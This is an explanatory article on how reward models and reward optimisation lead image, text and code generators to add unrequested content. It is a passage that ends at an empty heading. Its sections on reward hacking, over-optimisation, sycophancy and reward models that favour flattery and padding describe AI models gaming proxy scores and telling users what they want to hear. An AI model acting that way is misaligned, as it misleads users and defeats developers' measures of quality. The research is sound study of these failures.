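# Unrequested content that reward optimisation adds to images, text and code

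## What is unrequested content, and how do scores enter training?

Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images and code, often return more than the user asked for. Someone asks an image generator for a plain white mug and gets a mug with steam rising from it, flowers beside it and a sunset behind it. Someone asks a chatbot what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the chatbot puts the answer, 1889, under a heading, then adds a bulleted history of the tower and an offer to help plan a trip to Paris. A programmer asks a model to fix a loop that stops one item short. The fix only requires changing `<` to `<=`, but the model rewrites the whole function, with new variable names and extra error handling. Programmers call this over-editing, which means changing more of an existing program than the task requires.

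Training partly explains why models add unrequested content. Once a model can produce fluent text or convincing pictures, developers usually train it further to raise a score that stands for human preference or quality. Whatever raises the score tends to become more common, including things a particular user never wanted.

Unrequested content is anything in an output that the request neither asks for nor needs in order to be fulfilled. It can be good or bad. For example, if someone asks about the dose of a painkiller and the answer also warns about alcohol, the warning is unrequested, but most people would be glad of it.

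Errors and omissions are different from unrequested content. A chatbot that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 has made an error without adding anything, and an image of a mug without a handle has an omission. These faults can occur together with unrequested content, as when an image generator puts garbled lettering on a mug that should have had none, or when a long answer gives too much background and never gives the year.

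Additions can be hard to distinguish from choices that the request forces on the model. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a plain mug, and the model includes flowers and a sunset. Every picture of a mug needs a background, an angle and some kind of light, so the model has to choose any that the user doesn't specify. The flowers are clearly extra, since the picture would be complete without them. The sunset is less clear, because the picture needed some background. The word "plain" suggests a simpler one, such as a blank wall, though the user may have meant it to describe only the mug.

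Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, faced the same difficulty when they built a training score for image generators. They argue that extra elements can spoil a minimalist image even if the request prohibits none of them, but that if a user asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers by the road is a legitimate creative choice. They therefore had a language model sort requests into strict, neutral and open ones, and penalised additions only for strict requests. To check the sorting, two of the researchers labelled 400 requests blind. They agreed with the language model on 77.8% of the three-way labels, and on 89.5% when the only question was whether a request was strict. Because these researchers knew the categories well, the remaining disagreement suggests that even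 a careful definition of "unrequested" leaves some cases unclear.

### One laboratory's norm for reading a request

Developers must decide how models should handle details that a request leaves open. OpenAI publishes its policy in the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Under the policy, models working on longer tasks should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

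OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. The company's stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models must go beyond "just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, takes this to mean understanding what people actually want instead of following their words literally.

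The Spec also limits what a model may add. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage, which faults a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model puts its own judgement in place of the user's. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with the user when it sees an opportunity they might like. On that reading, a model that notices a second weakness in the programmer's function should mention it and leave the code alone until the programmer agrees.

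The revised Spec also covers material from earlier conversations or files. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Preferences the model infers from such context may never overrule an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to follow what people prefer. The heading over a one-line answer is therefore a fault only if the reader would rather not have it.

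This is one company's stated aim, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and help little in difficult cases. The Spec is useful as a standard for what counts as a good reading of a request, but it does not measure what models add or what users want.

### From pretraining to a reward model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, and an image generator learns to turn random noise into pictures that match their captions. A pretrained language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

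In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model also learns habits from these examples. If their writers often ended with an offer of further help, the model will pick that up before any scores are used in training.

Scores usually enter training through preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs for the same request, each labelled with the output that a person or another model preferred. Ban and colleagues had about 5 million preference votes, which visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing AI models, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 image generators. People can't vote on every picture that a model produces during training, so developers use the votes to train a reward model, which gives any output a number predicting how much people would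 prefer it. Ban and colleagues built theirs by adding a single layer to Qwen3.6-27B, an existing model that handles both text and images. The layer outputs one number for a request and a picture.

The usual way to get from votes to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of output *A* beating output *B* for a request *x* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

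$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the steaming mug 1.2 and the bare mug 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 voters in 100 will pick the steaming mug. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual votes as probable as possible. If 90 voters in 100 picked the steaming mug, training would push the difference up towards 2.2. If the voters split evenly, training would push it towards zero.

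The predicted votes depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would predict the same votes as any other pair 0.8 apart, so a score has no meaning without another output for the same request to compare it with. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem with votes. Many different reward functions fit the same preference data, and collecting more data does not fully fix this. If the better-lit pictures in the data also tend to have steam in them, the votes may fit a reward for light, a reward for steam or a mixture of the two.

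A scorer is anything that supplies the training score. A reward model is one kind, and another is a judge model, a language or vision model instructed to grade or compare outputs. The judge often uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Ban and colleagues used a language model to turn 10,000 image requests into about 182,000 questions, roughly 18 per request, on whether the objects, attributes, relations and styles that the user asked for appear in the picture. The score is the share of questions that the judge answers with yes. These criteria are presence-based, meaning they give credit for something the output contains. An absence-based criterion gives credit for something the output avoids, such as objects other than the mug. A language model produced about 26,000 absence-based questions for the same requests.

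For code, the scorer is often a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results. If the one-character fix and the rewritten function both pass every test, they earn the same score.

### Four ways to raise the score

Reward optimisation means changing a model, or selecting or adjusting its outputs, to raise a score. Researchers call the model being optimised the policy, and the model before optimisation the base model.

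In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, the scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers usually charge the policy for straying from a reference model, in most cases the model they started from. Lamparth and colleagues write the quantity to be maximised as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

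The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs *y*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavily this change is penalised. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of outputs identically and still produce different policies if one puts wider gaps between its scores.

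Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, takes several outputs for the same request, scores them and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that scored above average and less likely to produce those that scored below.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra: at the optimum of the objective above, the score of an output equals

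$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant that is the same for every output to that request. The constant drops out of any comparison. Developers can thus put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of *r* and train the policy on the preference pairs directly, which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the yardstick. Researchers have adapted both methods to image generators, under the names Flow-GRPO and Diffusion-DPO.

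In best-of-*n* sampling, the generator produces, say, 16 outputs for one request, the scorer rates them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This does not train the generator further.

Many image generators build each picture from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture. This allows one more method, noise optimisation, which adjusts the noise and leaves the generator unchanged. A program generates a picture, scores it, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and generates again, often for dozens of rounds.

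Reinforcement learning and DPO alter the model itself, so it can keep adding steam and flowers to later pictures even when no scorer is running. Best-of-*n* sampling and noise optimisation apply the scorer anew to each request, so its influence ends if the developer switches it off.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who blame a reward for the flowers beside the mug are making three claims: that the scorer favours flowers, that optimising against it makes flowers more common, and that users did not want them.

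A researcher can test whether the scorer favours flowers by using a minimal pair, which here means two pictures that are identical except that one has flowers. The scorer rates both pictures for the same request, and the researcher repeats this over many requests to see whether the picture with flowers reliably scores higher.

A result like that does not establish that training will fill pictures with flowers. The base model may draw them so rarely that training has little to reinforce, or another part of the score may outweigh them. Lamparth and colleagues add that how strongly a scorer appears to rely on a feature depends on the outputs used to measure it. Optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces, so a figure from a fixed test set may not hold for the trained policy. Direct evidence comes from counting flowers in the base model's and the policy's pictures for the same requests,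 preferably at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in its training). Even a clear rise needs a comparison run without the suspect reward, since something else in the training may have caused it.

Neither the pairs nor the counts measure what users wanted, and preference votes are weaker evidence of this than they seem. People vote on the whole picture, so someone who picks the flowered mug may simply prefer the lighting. Ban and colleagues found votes a poor guide even to whether a picture contains every object the user asked for. To learn whether an addition was welcome, a researcher has to look at what the request was for. A designer who needs the mug for a catalogue page must cut the flowers out, while someone making a birthday card might keep them.

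## Why does maximising a score add things nobody asked for?

Training can lead an image model to add flowers beside a mug even if nobody wants them there. Flowers only need to appear often in pictures that people like for other reasons. A scorer that learns from those pictures may give images with flowers a slightly higher score, and optimising for that score can make the model add flowers regularly.

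### How a feature earns credit

A reward model learns from votes on whole outputs. Suppose the image generators that draw mugs best also add steam most often. Steam will then appear in more winning pictures than losing ones, and a reward model can predict the votes better by scoring pictures with steam higher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such traits "survivor features". They argue that developers reduce a judgement about many qualities to one number, and that the traits that survive are easy to detect, such as length, formatting and high contrast in images. They offer this as a hypothesis to unify a large literature, not as a measurement.

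A feature can spread even if the score gives it no credit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, built a toy policy that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 requests. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a yes-or-no trait, which did not. With the same reward function throughout, GRPO made the trait more frequent when they made it more common among high-quality answers, and less frequent when they made it rarer among them.

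The change in the average level *T* of a trait over one training update is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where *s* is how much of the trait an output has and ω is the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. Biologists use the same expression, part of the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population. If the update favoured steaming mugs on average, steam becomes more common, whatever the reason they were favoured. Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely matched the measured change in how far wrong hints swayed the model.

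It follows that a trait can't grow if no output has it, because there is no probability to multiply.

### What the votes leave unsettled

Collecting more votes may not solve the problem because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, many different rewards can fit the same votes. Suppose that in every pair the winning picture is well lit and has steam, while the losing one is dim and has none. One reward model gives 2 points for good light and nothing for steam, another gives 2 points for steam and nothing for good light, and a third gives 1 point for each. All three score the winner 2 points higher, so a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

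The models' scores differ only for pictures that aren't in the data. A picture of a dimly lit mug with steam gets 0 points from the first model, 2 from the second and 1 from the third. If steam is easier to add than good light, optimising against the second model will produce many pictures of dimly lit mugs with steam.

In real data, some well-lit mugs have no steam, and votes on those images help separate the effect of steam from the effect of lighting. Pairs of images that differ only in steam would isolate its effect, but someone has to suspect that steam affects the votes before collecting them.

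Voters may also really prefer steam, in which case the credit accurately reflects their votes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how such a preference gets into the reward. The paper is about chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its algebra holds for any trait that an output either has or lacks. If the reward model fits the votes exactly, the average credit for a trait depends on the average strength of preference, measured in log-odds, across pairs where only one output has the trait, not on how many of those pairs favour it.

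For example, suppose a steaming mug has a 55% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the steam hides the company logo and the chance drops to 5%. The average log-odds is about −0.11, so steam gets a small penalty even though it is the favourite in most pairs. A strong dislike in a few cases can protect users from an addition if the data includes those cases.

### How optimisation multiplies a small credit

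The usual training objective is the average score minus β times the divergence from the reference model, which is here the base model. Imagine that training could give each output any probability it liked, as long as the probabilities for a request add up to 1. At the best possible policy, no small shift of probability improves the objective, which for every output *y* means

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

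where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. The new probability of an output is its old probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of score therefore multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by e^(1/β).

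Suppose 20% of the base model's outputs are embellished, and embellishment adds 1 point to the score, with scores otherwise equal. The odds of an embellished output start at 1 to 4. With β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the embellished share to 65%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the share is 93%. Halving β squares the multiplier, so a developer who loosens the penalty a little to get better answers may also get far more embellishment.

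Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar effect. If the scorer always prefers an embellished output to a plain one, the user sees a plain output only when all *n* candidates are plain. If 80% of candidates are plain, the chance of that is 0.8ⁿ, so the user sees an embellished output 59% of the time at *n* = 4 and 97% of the time at *n* = 16. Best-of-*n* uses only the ranking, so a preference of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a preference of a whole point, as long as nothing else about the outputs changes their order.

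In practice, outputs also differ in many other ways. Shapira and colleagues proved a more general result for the ideal policy: the share of a trait rises exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher among base outputs that have the trait than among those that lack it. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring outputs can determine whether the share rises. Suppose 20% of base pictures are embellished. Plain pictures all score 0, while nine in ten embellished pictures score −0.5 and the tenth scores 3, which gives embellished pictures a lower average of −0.15. With β = 5 their share falls slightly below 20%, but with β = 1 it rises to 39%, even though a comparison of average scores would predict a fall.

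Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward optimisation makes a model more or less likely to agree with a user who hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising for the same reward model can therefore make a trait more common for some requests and less common for others, and an average over all requests may hide both effects.

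### Why additions cost so little

A flourish could earn some credit and still stay rare if the scorer took points off for clutter. Scores built from rubrics seldom do. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the standard rubric score as a measure of recall, meaning the share of the wanted items that an answer contains:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

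Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Other content in the answer affects the score only if a criterion covers it.

If a rubric lists five equally weighted facts about the Eiffel Tower, a four-sentence answer that gives four of them scores 0.8. Adding ten more sentences, one of which contains the fifth fact, raises the score to 1.0, and the other nine don't lower it. Precision, the share of the answer that was wanted, falls from 4 sentences in 4 to 5 in 14, but the score doesn't include it. A policy that never sees the rubric will do best, on average, by covering everything the rubric might mention.

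Absence-based criteria can penalise unnecessary content, but developers write fewer of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on a rubric collection in which presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and the models' answers became more complete but less concise. Ban and colleagues generated seven times as many presence-based image questions as absence-based ones. I don't think carelessness alone explains this, because a short list can cover what a picture of a mug must contain, but no list can cover everything it should leave out.

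The penalty for diverging from the base model applies whether a policy adds more unrequested content or less, so it can't replace a penalty on the unrequested content itself. If the base model decorates 20% of its pictures, the penalty also applies to a policy that stops decorating them.

Reward models trained on votes are different because they can learn to penalise clutter if voters did. We can't tell from the argument about rubrics whether they have learned this. Test suites usually don't penalise needless code, as long as the code passes.

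### A habit costs more than a single flourish

A sunset behind one mug may be charming, but it is tiresome behind all 200 mugs in a shop's catalogue. A voter who sees only one pair of pictures can't see the repetition. A score of the form *r*(*x*, *y*) can't reflect it either, because it depends on only one request and one output. The two-hundredth sunset therefore scores as high as the first.

Nearly balanced votes can therefore make a feature appear in nearly every output. Suppose people pick the steaming mug over the bare one 60 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model converts that into a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model draws steam in 20% of its pictures and β is 0.1, the ideal policy draws it in about 94%.

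The ideal policy keeps some variety, because outputs with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards sameness to the goal of maximising the average score. The penalty counteracts that pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, so that common outcomes earn less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training may preserve less variety than the formula predicts. A real model often can't reproduce the ideal probabilities, and with a small β it may reach a high score most easily by concentrating on a handful of outputs. This prediction is qualitative, so the paper doesn't estimate how much variety would be lost at a given β.

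### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means that a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

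The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with constants *a* and *b* fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-*n* formula the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is gone by *d* = *a*/*b*. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to *n* = 60,000. More preference data improved the gold scores and delayed the decline. The divergence penalty mostly acted like stopping the training early. It did not buy a better gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

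Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a formula of the same form fits results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and models that training had changed less, relied more on simple features such as length.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

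$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted divergence. Past the point where *K* matches log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real gain and risks a loss. They checked the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of log *M* fitted the best achievable gold score closely. That is a slow return on data. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise √(log *M*) by only about 40%. They tested best-of-*n* and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, and leave human voters and actual policy training for later work.

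Training against current judge models also shows the pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. The weak judge's score rose steeply while the stronger models' score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a judge that agreed more closely with the stronger models, the benchmark score was still rising at the end of training. A better judge can therefore delay over-optimisation, sometimes beyond the end of a training run.

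Quality can fall without the model adding more content. Gao and colleagues tracked scores, not features of the output, so their curves don't show what the models did to earn the extra points. In a more direct example, Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the standard rubric score. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained model's to the base model's only 3.1% of the time.

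### Can any score be raised without risk?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to raise a proxy, a score that stands in for the true goal. They call a proxy and a true goal hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. If no such switch exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

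In their first example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2. Leaving something out of a score can thus be harmless or harmful, depending on what else the score leaves out.

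The harmless case relies on the robot following one of a few fixed plans. But a generative model gives every output a probability, and training can shift those probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same value.

A scorer can rank individual outputs correctly and still favour a worse policy. Suppose a bare mug has a true value of 10, a mug with flowers 6 and a mug without a handle 0, and the scorer gives them 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always draws mugs with flowers has an average true value of 6 and an average score of 4. A policy that draws bare mugs half the time and mugs without handles the other half averages 5 on both. Training that moved from the first policy to the second would raise the average score but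 make the pictures worse on average.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach them. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite earlier experiments with hand-built proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A fall from a peak, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, would meet this test only if the gold score ended below its starting point. This test is probably more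 useful to developers, since almost every learned score fails the strict one.

### Which features grow, and whether anyone minds

The reweighting formula needs two inputs for each feature: how common it is in the base model's outputs, and how the scores of outputs with and without it compare. Without them, the formula can't predict that optimisation will add flowers instead of steam, or headings instead of apologies. It also doesn't imply that features accumulate. If embellishment lowers the score by one point instead of raising it by one, the same 20% share falls to about 3% at β = 0.5.

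The measurements make forecasts possible. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. But the developers had already defined those parts of the reward, and an unrequested habit is often one that nobody thought to measure. The covariance equation that Soubki and colleagues used is less useful for forecasting, because calculating ω requires the probabilities from after the update. Correcting one habit can also change the forecast for others, because optimisation may shift to a different feature that the scorer favours.

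Even a perfect forecast of which additions will become more common would not show whether users want them. The formula contains only scores and probabilities, so it reflects users' wishes only as far as the score does. It applies equally to the spread of a useful warning about alcohol in answers about painkillers and of flowers beside mugs.

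## What do reward models for text prefer when the request stays the same?

Researchers can use minimal pairs, answers that differ in only one feature, to test whether that feature raises a reward model's score. They don't need to train a policy against the model to do this. If people also choose between the paired answers, researchers can see where the model's scores differ from human preferences. The feature could be a heading above the year the Eiffel Tower opened, a phrase such as "not X, but Y" or, for an image scorer, the race or gender of the person in the picture.

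### Why a plain correlation is weaker evidence

Comparing the scores of existing long and short answers would be easier, but it can't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more accurate or better organised. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of film reviews in which the negative ones also have more typos. The difference in average score between positive and negative reviews then includes the effect of typos as well as tone, however many reviews there are.

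Minimal pairs avoid this problem, but researchers usually create them by asking a language model to change one feature and nothing else, and the model often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o's version began with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and it scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores would make the vowel appear to have lowered the score by 2 points.

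Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. The two rewritten versions were equally clean, so comparing them gave the right answer, which was that the vowel had no effect. For an answer that lacks the feature at first, the estimated effect is the average of

$$r(x, y') - r(x, y'')$$

where *y*′ is the answer after a rewrite that adds the feature, and *y*″ is *y*′ after a second rewrite that removes it. This works if the rewriter makes the same sort of accidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

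On several public reward models, this method found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. They also point out that adding a feature to answers that lack it can change the score by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding the feature matters more for predicting whether training will spread it.

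### Five features, judged by reward models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used twice-rewritten pairs to test five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, flattery (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 requests, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken it. The requests for length, structure and jargon came from a public chatbot site, those for flattery contained an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing.

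Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people voted on each pair. Paid participants voted on four of the features, but the researchers voted on vagueness themselves because those questions needed expertise. The appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received the flattery instruction, some "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

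The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. But people chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time, so the reward models' preference for length, though weaker, was much further from what people wanted.

The reward models failed differently on jargon. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Training with such a reward model may not push a policy towards jargon, but it won't discourage it either.

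The reward models and people chose the flattering answer at similar overall rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Random choices would disagree on about half, so the reward models and people agreed little about which flattering answers were better. Three judge models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

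Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of voters on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably due to noise in the votes. The published agreement rates imply that, excluding ties and three-way splits, all three voters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs and one in five of the flattery pairs, and even a perfect scorer could disagree with a two-to-one majority fairly often.

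### Where the preferences come from

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In the 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from it, the imbalances were modest. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data. This explanation fits the results for length and vagueness better than those for structure, where people's preference was also much stronger on the rewritten pairs than in the training data. In ordinary data, an answer with a list may be worse in some other way, which would weaken the pattern.

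*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how such amplification could happen. It reports that reward models rely too heavily on simple cues such as length, and memorise the training pairs that contradict them. Memorising these exceptions doesn't help the models score unfamiliar answers, so they go back to rewarding the cue. Optimisation can make this worse, because it tends to produce answers unlike those in the training data.

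### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the preferences. For each feature, they took between 500 and 1,000 training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model on these pairs, in which the answer with the feature was always the rejected one.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The effect varied widely between features, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

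| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The small increases for flattery and structure could also be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that the new pairs taught the reward models to penalise these features. Before that, the models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones slightly less often. The method assumes that a feature is bad, so its value depends on the evidence for that assumption.

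### Newer reward models sometimes penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three recent ones from the Skywork family, a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one called DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, they used school maths questions, where an answer can grow longer and remain correct. Each question had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model that ignored padding would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded.

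None of the five did. DeBERTa chose correct answers more often when they were padded, the classic length bias. Several of the newer models chose padded correct answers less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

These results are consistent with the 60.1% preference for longer answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in an earlier generation of Skywork models. Their test used everyday questions, where a longer answer may contain extra information. It is therefore too general to say that reward models prefer long answers. A correlation between score and length can also be misleading. Scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, tended to rise with length across RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, but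 the model penalised padding on the maths questions.

The other tests found preferences in all five models:

- **Uncertainty.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models still preferred the confident one. They may therefore discourage an addition that would sometimes help the user.
- **Agreement with the user.** The researchers took questions for which a reward model normally gave the correct answer the highest score, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
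- **Position.** When the researchers moved the correct option within a list, results changed by between 2% and 28%.
- **The style of particular models.** Scores varied with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

The last finding was new. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable 4,800 answers were relative to the median for the other nine, then correlated these relative probabilities with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. A reward model may therefore score the habits of one model family higher than those of another. This test didn't use minimal pairs, though, so some of the correlation may reflect differences in answer quality.

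### Removing a preference without retraining

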